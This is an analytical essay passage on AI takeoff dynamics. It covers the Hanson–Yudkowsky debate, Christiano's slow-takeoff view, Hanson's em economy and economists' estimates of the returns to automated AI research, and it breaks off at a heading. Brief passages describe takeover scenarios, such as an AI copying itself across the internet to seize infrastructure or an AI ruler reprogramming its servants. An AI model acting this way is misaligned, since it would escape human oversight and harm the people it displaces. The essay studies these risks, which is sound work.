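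The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

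Yudkowsky thought that whether a competitor takes over, as the first humans did and Engelbart did not, depends partly on how quickly it can use its output to make its next improvement. This seems right about Engelbart, because a researcher with a mouse works slightly faster but still has to do the thinking. His failure to take over is therefore better evidence about office tools than about software that does the research itself.

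An AI developer also gives up less revenue by keeping secrets than a toolmaker would. A toolmaker has to hand over the lathe it sells, but an AI developer can sell answers from a model running on its own computers while keeping the model, the training method and any better version to itself. Competition limits this advantage, because a developer that holds back too much will lose customers to one that doesn't. Rivals also learn something from whatever the developer sells, and how much of an edge it keeps depends on how much they learn.

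Prakash Narayanan, who spent almost twenty years in investment banking and private equity, expects AI much sooner than Hanson did but makes a similar argument based on money. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira, he says he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. He still thinks no single AI will dominate the future, because AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre. That cost is a serious obstacle for a small project, but less of one for a project that already has more money than its rivals.

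### Intelligence as many modules

The four steps don't depend on any theory of intelligence, but Hanson's own theory explains why he doubted that any private discovery could be large enough to matter.

By "intelligence" Hanson means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. In his account, the brain is full of specialised modules that evolution has refined, and most tasks use many of them at once. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and Hanson points out that separate modules would produce this pattern even without a single underlying power. If arithmetic and map-reading each use twenty modules and share ten, someone with good versions of those ten will tend to be good at both, even if the quality of each module varies independently.

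Programmers have likewise built up libraries of software modules over decades. Software tends to break outside the setting it was written for, so much of their work is writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different settings. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules, and one that innovates far better than the rest of the world would need much better versions of them. Hanson thought a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce all these better modules. He also thought a general theory of learning would not avoid this work, because being much better at learning would mean being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

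Hanson thinks it is a mistake to picture superintelligence as something one project could invent. He compares this to a person in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith making industry by himself and using it to rule his town. In fact, industry required thousands of inventions, and it is spread across thousands of places and controlled by thousands of people.

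The analogy counts against a lone inventor, but it doesn't establish how many inventions superintelligence needs. On that question, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small modular ones. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. In the 2008 debate, he considered the opposite assumption, that a project finds twenty deep insights in a row and each doubles its system's effectiveness. The system would then improve about a millionfold. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough, and he knew of no evidence for such a dense run of insights.

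Yudkowsky answered that AI systems might not be able to share content. AIs of different design store what they learn in different forms, so a new system can learn from examples more easily than it can import another's concepts. If so, each project would have to improve mostly by itself, and one might get far ahead of the others. Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that academic visionaries build incompatible systems because they are more interested in writing papers than in making things work. He argued that commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

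In the same post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of that. Hanson replied that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them things. An AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity has already worked out.

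By 2016 Hanson had fifteen arguments against a local explosion, which Muehlhauser quotes from *The Age of Em*. Several repeat that architecture has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that new architectures are increasingly rare. Others concern evolution, including the point that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. Most of the rest concern the economics of research. He argues that research may be underfunded, but not vastly so, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

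These economic arguments are useful because they don't depend on how anyone builds an AI. But Hanson gives each only a few words, and some are hard to apply to machines. We can't infer what a million copies of a good researcher would produce from the fact that a few human geniuses don't produce most research progress. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his flat statements nearly as strongly as he implies. Muehlhauser agreed, though he considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local explosion.

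### Do discoveries come in large pieces?

Hanson later described much of the disagreement as being about "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019) explains as the extent to which AI progress comes from a few big improvements rather than a slow, steady trickle of small ones. A team that finds a big improvement might jump well ahead of the others. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, each team is likely to find some of them, and no single one matters much.

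Yudkowsky thought there had been an unusually large advance in AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded human knowledge of the board game Go and then played better than its predecessor. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one large advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

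Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy, since bigger advances attract more citations. The spread of citations has nearly the same shape in most fields once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson expected that they would not be, but he gave no figures for AI. He admitted that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy its progress was. The test also cannot detect unpublished discoveries, and the local explosion that worries Yudkowsky starts with one.

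In Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), lumpiness refers to how many tasks one system does, rather than to the size of a single discovery, as before. Hanson was responding to a report by Eric Drexler, who expected powerful AI to take the form of many specialised services, often from separate firms. One service might translate, another might design systems, and a third might test them. Improving AI would itself be a service, so no single system would have to improve itself.

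Critics doubted that the services would stay separate. Rohin Shah argued from experience with deep learning that if developers can train a single system to do a whole job, it will outperform one that people have divided into parts. Another critic argued that merging services will probably be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have since found that a firm does better to make something itself, rather than buy it, when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars don't expect firms to become huge even without regulation. Hanson thought people were making a similar mistake about software, and that systems of much larger scope would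 need much more internal structure than the machine learning systems of 2019 had.

Shah has been closer to the truth so far about the range of tasks one system can handle. The leading models of 2026 can each translate, write programs and do mathematics, and their developers did not assemble them from separate products for each task. But this doesn't mean there will be only one such system, since several companies could each have a general model.

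### Having a trait and being able to use it

Copying could still give an AI project an edge even though all software can be copied, because extra copies of an AI researcher could make discoveries that extra copies of a spreadsheet could not.

Suppose five laboratories employ a thousand researchers each. One of them finishes a program that can do a researcher's whole job, and it has enough computers to run fifty thousand copies. It now has the equivalent of 51,000 researchers, while the others still have a thousand each. All five have software that they can copy, edit and run at machine speed, but only one has software that can do research. This seems to me the best reply to Hanson, because it shows how one project could gain a lead from these advantages even though all software shares them.

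A reader of Hanson's 2018 post on lumpiness came close to this point with the atomic bomb, an example of how progress can come in small steps but become useful all at once. Many small improvements went into the first bomb, but the size of the largest possible explosion stayed at zero until the pieces fitted together, when it jumped to 22 kilotons.

But the other laboratories would probably have something much better than spreadsheets. If one laboratory's AI can do a researcher's whole job, the next laboratory's can probably do most of it. Suppose the leader's system does 99% of the work and a rival's does 95%, with people doing the rest. If the machines' share takes almost no time, then by Amdahl's law the leader could work up to a hundred times as fast as before and the rival up to twenty times. The leader's fivefold advantage is large, but the rival is also much faster than it was. The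 leader's system may also have been at 95% only a few months earlier.

The same sum shows why the last few per cent of the work matter so much. Once none of the work needs people, they no longer limit output, and the limits become the number of chips and the time experiments take. A rival that still needs people for a small part of the work can produce far less than the leader. Whether it catches up depends on how long it takes to automate that part and how much the leader can do in that time.

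AI has so far gained research ability gradually, doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' work, but the next stage could be much more abrupt. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it has already started to automate mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Copied AIs could then do research on an enormous scale, but this would favour one project only if the others couldn't soon do the same.

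Hanson makes an exception for emulations. In the 2014 review he wrote that he could see a plausible story of sudden gain from them, because almost-working emulations aren't very useful. A translation program that gets nine sentences in ten right is useful, but a copied brain missing a tenth of its functions may not be able to hold a job. Rivals one step behind would then have little to use or sell, while the first project to succeed would have a complete adult worker to copy. Hanson described this as moving a lot of intelligence from humans to machines rather than creating it. He set the case aside in the review, and elsewhere he expected emulations to form a broad, competitive economy.

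Emulations are software and all share the same advantages, so if a project could still make a sudden gain with them, as Hanson allows, shared advantages aren't enough to rule out a lead. Ordinary software becomes useful bit by bit, and this protects rivals because they have something valuable before anyone finishes. Hanson's conclusion about designed AI therefore depends on research ability becoming useful gradually, as translation software does, rather than only once it is complete, as a copied brain would.

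### One large system or several small ones

Shared traits could also favour whoever has most of them. Suppose a system of size s makes discoveries at a rate proportional to s raised to some power a, and compare one system of size ten with ten separate systems of size one:

| Power a | One system of size 10 | Ten systems of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 15.8 | 10 |

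When a is above 1, the largest system produces more innovation than its smaller rivals combined, even though they all run the same kind of software. It wouldn't need secrecy, because it could sell every discovery and still be the most productive, as long as it spent enough of the proceeds on staying the largest. Ten small systems might also do worse than the table shows, because they would repeat one another's experiments unless they shared results.

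Hanson accepts that a local explosion could happen by another route. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* describes a threshold effect or an economy of scale that gives a larger system abilities well out of proportion to its size. He doubts this will happen, because large organisations don't show such an effect today. He told Hanania that any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet corporations improve slowly and none has taken over the world.

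The comparison is less reassuring for software than for firms, since copies of one program may avoid some of the problems that make large companies hard to manage. But Hanson points out in *AI Risk, Again* (2023) that a system that suddenly outgrew the world would have to be extremely good at managing its own enormous internal coordination problems. Nobody has run an organisation of a billion copies, so we don't know how hard coordinating them would be.

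It also matters whether "larger" means more minds or bigger ones. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that Hanson modeled minds as black boxes, much like people but cheaper to make, without considering what happens when someone enlarges or redesigns one. He wrote that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, and he valued bigger and better-designed minds above extra ones. If he is right about AI, a project would gain little by running ten times as many copies of the same model but might gain a great deal by training a model ten times as large.

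Hanson was arguing against a scenario in which the project starts out tiny. Returns to size would instead favour a project that is already big, and its rivals and government would have known about it for years. Such a project would also need much less relative growth. If it began with a tenth of the rest of the world's ability to improve software, it would have to gain tenfold on the rest of the world to draw level, compared with ten-thousandfold in the earlier example. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker against large developers, even if he is right about small ones.

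### What large neural networks have changed

Hanson reconsidered his position in May 2022 in a post called "Foom Update", reprinted in the collection *Our Future*. New AI systems had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, using fairly simple architectures, basic algorithms, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. He acknowledged that these systems suggest architecture substantially influences performance, "though not obviously at a level out of line" with earlier AI.

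I think this concedes too little. Hanson's modules were a problem for a small project because people had to write thousands of them, one at a time. A single training process gives a large neural network abilities in translation, programming and much else. The finished network may well contain something like modules, and Hanson insisted in 2019 that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure, but nobody had to design each module. A better training method or a larger training run can also improve many abilities together, whereas Hanson had argued that there is no one place to improve intelligence.

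If human-level AI arrives much sooner than Hanson predicted, that would also be evidence against his modules premise. In 2019, according to Bergal, he still thought it was a century away, or perhaps several. He had reached such dates partly by looking at how slowly people build up software that can compete with the brain's modules.

His views on content have held up better. He told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of the human heritage, and developers supplied this by training networks on enormous amounts of human writing, without needing the hand-built libraries he had in mind. Much of that writing is available to every developer, so large networks owe their success partly to a resource that rivals share.

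The 2022 post also included two observations directly about local explosions. The new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. The first observation is out of date now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The second still supports Hanson's view, because the largest gains in the field's history did not put one developer far ahead.

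In 2023 Hanson added that a language model with human-level performance would still not be able to improve itself explosively. Even to try, it would have to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures, and it might still fail. That requirement was reasonable at the time, but AI systems are now taking on more of this work. In *AI Risk, Again*, he also requires the project to stop everyone else from using its key innovation while the explosion lasts, which is harder to do.

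To support that doubt, Hanson writes that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have started from a single innovation, but each time large parts of the relevant world grew together, and no tiny part exterminated the rest. His 2008 list of cases was less reassuring because it included the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors. Farming and industry left far more survivors, which he attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily between competitors by then.

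## The view that growth could be fast and still favour no single project

Someone can expect digital minds to transform the world within a few years and still doubt that one project would end up in front. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, takes roughly this position in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He expects a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps. He calls the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. But he adds that any rich and technically capable group not too far behind the leaders could speed up its own AI research in the same way.

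He considers an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person and so, at best, does the work of 10,000 engineers. He expects the world to have far more AI developers than that by the time such a system exists, so one copy would not outproduce them. With enough hardware, though, its owner could run enough copies to do more thinking than all the human experts together. But a rival with a similar system and hardware could do the same.

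Tomasik also expects plenty of slightly weaker AIs to exist by the time human-level AI arrives, so he compares imagining human-level AI in today's world to imagining a Tyrannosaurus in a human city. Weaker AIs might protect people from stronger ones, much as an automatic circuit breaker did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Prices spiralled down faster than people could understand, and the circuit breaker stopped the fall just as fast.

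Tomasik also doubts that self-improvement is the turning point people take it for. At present, AI systems are being improved by designers far more intelligent than they are. An AI that redesigns itself has to improve something as intelligent as itself, with no better system to copy. Tomasik compares this to business, where the market leader has to invent while a competitor can study what the leader sells. He was comparing machines with people, but the same reasoning suggests that a second AI project would have an easier job than the first.

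He does leave open another route to takeover. An AI with only human ability that spread copies of itself over the internet might seize control of infrastructure without improving itself.

### Calendar time and thinking time

Tomasik distinguishes progress per calendar year from progress per year of thinking. Suppose a discovery takes a century of thought, and the researchers are digital minds that run a thousand times as fast as people. They make the discovery in about five weeks. If the next discovery takes two centuries of thought and the one after that takes four, progress per year of thinking slows sharply, but the researchers still complete all seven centuries of research in less than nine calendar months.

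A rival project whose minds run at the same speed keeps up, but a short lag on the calendar becomes a long one in thinking time. At a thousand times human speed, a one-month lag amounts to 83 years of thinking. Tomasik's view therefore depends heavily on the proviso that the other groups are not too far behind.

Tomasik also repeats Hanson's point that faster minds might give the economy a single jump rather than a permanently higher rate of growth. Replacing human researchers with ones that think a thousand times as fast multiplies the pace of research once. The pace keeps rising only if something else does too, such as the number of researchers. Tomasik thinks even a single jump could radically change the balance of power between people and machines.

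### An economy of copied workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of rapid growth without a single winner. Hanson assumes that emulations, or ems, become cheap while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He applies standard economics and other sciences to work out how ems would live.

Hanson expects copying to lower almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI workers in general. If workers multiply much faster than the other things they need, each extra worker adds less. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

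Hanson estimates that the hardware cost of an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. One em at a thousand times human speed therefore costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed, and does about as much thinking. A fast em is worth having when a job can't be divided or when someone has to coordinate many others, so Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast. But a project with twice its rival's hardware gets about twice as much thinking, whether it runs a few fast ems or many slow ones.

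For this reason Hanson does not think fast minds would speed up growth much. He expects growth to come mainly from factories. Today's factories can turn out machines quickly, but new workers take decades to grow up. In an em economy, factories could make labour as fast as they make everything else. He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on the time today's factories would need to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth.

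In an interview on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, Hanson said that farming economies doubled about every thousand years, vastly faster than foraging ones, and that each change of era made the economy double at least 50 times as fast. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Another fifty-fold speedup would cut that to less than four months, so the estimate of a few weeks depends on either a bigger jump or the argument from factories. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson gives a doubling time of a few months or faster. Two earlier changes of era are weak evidence for the size of a third. Even a doubling time of a few months, however, would be far faster than any growth in the industrial era. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 17 million-fold in two years.

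### Why no clan rules

Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Wages would then be extremely concentrated, since billions of people would have no successful copies, but they would still be spread across a thousand clans. Members of a clan would trust each other more than family members do today, and clans would raise money, bargain and take part in politics as units. Work teams, however, would want a variety of information and ways of thinking, which one clan can't supply. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities and to use up many resources on lobbying. He also expects emulations to try many policies to curb these coalitions.

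He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to reorganise an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. This rules out the digital advantage Yudkowsky considered most important, because no clan can redesign itself to be far better than the rest. The em economy therefore illustrates how copying and speed could transform the world without a single winner, but not what would happen if one project found a much better design. Hanson expects human-level AI software to come only after the em economy has doubled many times, and even then he thinks it quite unlikely to explode in one small place.

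The leading project might also start with only a small lead. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, argued that nobody would spend a trillion dollars on a 1% chance of emulating a brain, but that dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion. News of the first working emulation would attract enormous investment. Since he could think of few very different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Teams would then have to make emulations cheaper through thousands of small improvements, and the first team to build one might not be the first to sell one. He allowed that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

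Carl Shulman, whose work on superorganisms came two years later, replied to Hanson's post that the first project with cheap ems would stop depending on outside talent. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, only hardware limits how many the project can employ. In Shulman's notation, s is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving ems, h is the project's hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

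ds/dt = h · e(s)

If e rises in proportion to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals, and with ten times the hardware it doubles ten times as often. Shulman thought a government would probably take over such a project and give it much of the nation's computing capacity. If that didn't happen, the project could earn money for hardware by selling books, music and games made by its ems, without releasing any copies of them.

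Hanson answered that anyone with money can invest in research. A project that uses its own ems gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so its research is not really cheaper than anyone else's. This is right if ems are for rent, because rivals can then hire them to do research too. It is much less convincing if the project keeps its ems to itself, as Shulman argued a profit-seeking firm might do for a time to protect a valuable monopoly.

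In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says how the transition to ems happens depends on which of three technologies arrives last. If cheap computers arrive last, people will see ems coming and the transition will be broad. If brain scanning arrives last, people will still see ems coming, but the transition will be narrow. If models of how brain cells work arrive last, the transition will be narrow and unexpected. A competitive em economy could therefore develop even if only a few groups shared in its start.

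### Christiano's version

Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's scenario less relevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual takeoff. Christiano restated and extended the case in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, and his version applies to any kind of AI.

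Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. If a developer can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that would transform the world. The developer of that earlier AI would make enormous profits for six months. Competitors would anticipate this and invest too, so whoever built the more powerful system would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions on research.

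Christiano doesn't expect growth to be slow. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three. But he expected each stage to grow out of the one before. If some system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was a system that could do so in a month, and the earlier system's explosion would have come first.

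Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. When he and Yudkowsky discussed this, the world economy was growing by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts compares this definition with Bostrom's categories of speed, under which much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast of this kind by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Davidson considers "slow" a misnomer for that.

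The test measures how gradual the change is, not how many projects contribute to it. If one company's AI produced all the extra output, the world would still pass the test, even though that company would account for half the world economy after four years. Christiano expects many developers to be investing heavily in the same technology, and concludes from this that no project will get far ahead.

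### Would output show it?

Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI kills everyone. One of his reasons for thinking earlier systems might add little to world output was that much economic activity requires permission. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing. He added that a company with a world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

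He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. He added that inventors often succeed where few others are looking. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Similarly, the AI industry as a whole might spend a trillion dollars while one project spent a billion on the approach that mattered, before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

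That last argument is the most damaging to the view that no project pulls far ahead, because a project in that position would have no close competitors. Christiano granted that jumps happen in neglected areas. He thought AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, succeeded largely because a big laboratory took on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. But he expected every relevant part of AI to attract huge sums, and said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. On regulation, he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, robots, solar panels and data centres.

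Coding assistants have since developed much as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he thought OpenAI's first Codex model was not yet useful, but expected a series of slightly better assistants to eventually speed up programming a great deal, as they now do at the leading laboratories. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he would not be much surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Christiano complained that such a view predicts nothing unusual until the end, when it is too late to learn from the outcome.

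Yudkowsky's claim about output has better support. In *Import AI 459*, Clark (2026) reports estimates by Anton Korinek and other economists. They put the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025 and found that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, though this growth is largely invisible in GDP. American spending on computing power for AI rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. AI output rose almost 24-fold over the same year, so the computing cost of each unit fell by about 90%. Prices fell almost as fast, so revenue grew far less than output. World output may therefore be a poor warning signal, though the cause here is falling prices and the sector's small size, whereas Yudkowsky had stressed regulation. The spending figures also fit Christiano's forecast that investment would rise rapidly, and they don't show the tenfold jump in one year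 that would have worried him.

### Machines that already build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that self-improvement is much older than AI. He takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain Intel chips. A faster chip lets them run better simulations and hand more of the design work to software, which helps them design the next chip. Intel has had this feedback loop for decades without explosive growth, and Naam notes that large technology companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger.

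Engineers are also only one part of the process. Vinding imagines a million times as many agents suddenly working on better software. Chip production and energy would soon hold them back, and improving those takes the whole economy, including mines, power stations and transport. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. He doubts that it can, because economic growth declined slightly during decades of exponential growth in computing power, and because many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more.

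The Intel example is good evidence that a feedback loop need not produce runaway growth, but human engineers did an essential part of the work in every cycle. A loop in which software does all the design might behave differently. The limit on efficiency also doesn't stop anyone from building more machines. In Hanson's scenario, rapid growth comes from factories that do this, staffed by copied workers.

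Vinding's argument is stronger against a local explosion than against a fast one. If progress needs the whole economy, a project has to buy most of what it uses, and its suppliers can sell to its rivals too. But relying on suppliers doesn't guarantee that projects will be equal. Yudkowsky mentioned the chipmaker TSMC, which had an advantage its competitors lacked, even though several firms in the industry were investing billions.

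### What happens to people

Tomasik and Hanson do not expect unaided humans to keep up. Tomasik writes that even in a soft takeoff, people would eventually be unable to follow the pace of AI thinking, as already happens in some automated share trading. Power would then have to pass to faster emulations, to AIs that people trusted, or to both.

In Hanson's em economy, humans can't earn wages, but they may still get rich because their assets gain value as the economy grows. If the economy grew tenfold and human wealth doubled, people would have twice as much as before but a fifth of their former share. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, and advises readers to hold assets that don't depend on their wages. This advice is little help to people without assets, and it relies on institutions continuing to protect those who have them. In *Robin Hanson's The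 Age of Em*, a critique published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that only about 2% of the book deals with biological humans. He also asks how Hanson expects readers to react when he tells them that "ordinary humans" will be "sidelined".

Tomasik thinks competition between AIs will probably end eventually, either with one faction conquering the others or with all of them settling into a stable agreement. Many systems of similar ability might keep a balance of power for a while. But a ruler that runs on computers can reprogram its servants to want to obey, which no king could do, so it is unlikely to lose power through rebellion.

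## Whether software that does research improves faster and faster

The result of Bostrom's rate equation depends on whether a system gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Bostrom had no measurement to settle this in 2014, but economists have since reduced the question to a single number and begun to estimate it. The number matters even if no project pulls ahead, because it bears on whether AI progress would keep accelerating or speed up only once.

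### The research loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The second assumption leaves out the slowest part of the loop, building new chip factories.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The second doubling needs more papers because the easy ideas have been used. If it needs six, two researchers take three months to write them, and if the third needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the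 number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling is quicker still. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months.

The returns to research effort, written r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Eth and Davidson also count gains in ability, treating an improvement as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

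If r is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of cumulative research, which is growth by a factor of 2^1.43 = 2.69. Each doubling therefore needs 2.69 times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so the doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

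| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1.0 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.4 | 30 days | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days | 14 days |
| 3.0 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. They take about ten months when r is 0.7, five when it is 1, and two and a half when it is 3. When r is above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Growth slows down when r is below 1, but it can still be substantial. At 0.7, the 32-fold gain in ten months is, by Eth and Davidson's very rough estimate, in the same range as the pace of AI progress in early 2025, which also benefited from new chips.

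Hanson's point that faster minds might raise output only once fits into the same model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the model as an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. The growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β. If a developer replaces its staff with fast minds and never improves them, E jumps once and then stays constant while A keeps rising, so the growth rate jumps and then declines. Hanson is right about that case. But if the AI researchers run on the software they are improving, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), which keeps rising as long as λ is larger than β. Since r equals λ/β, this is the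 same condition as before.

Speed and copying alone raise research output once, because they determine how much research a given stock of chips can do. Growth accelerates only if editing the software keeps raising that amount enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

The first jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert AI would need no more computing power than current systems. Also, 20 million researchers would not get thousands of times as much done if they had to share the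 same chips for their experiments.

### What r might be

Economists estimate r from human research, comparing the growth of a field's efficiency with the growth of its workforce, because nobody can yet measure r in a laboratory that AI runs alone. Across algorithms in general, for example, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying heavily on this estimate.

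Epoch AI made more careful estimates by counting the authors who published in each field. Its median estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for less closely related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. Chan and colleagues rely on a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Only one of their three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

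These figures could be wrong in either direction. They mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and they don't count gains in ability that no number of weaker researchers could replace. Eth and Davidson think that including both could put r between 1 and 4. But human researchers had more compute every year, and the estimates may credit them with progress that the extra chips made possible. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when they don't. With the number of chips held fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

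To estimate how fast growth might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. At these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, about as long as a doubling takes now, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ above 1 is surprising because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same would delay the tenfold speed-up only from 17 months to about 23. The forecast depends much more on whether r is above 1 and stays there.

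Software can't keep improving faster and faster forever, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. But Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit would be just above human level. By common estimates, a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 needed nearly 10^26 in training. If brains are any guide, AI could learn with far less computation than it uses now.

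### When experiments run short

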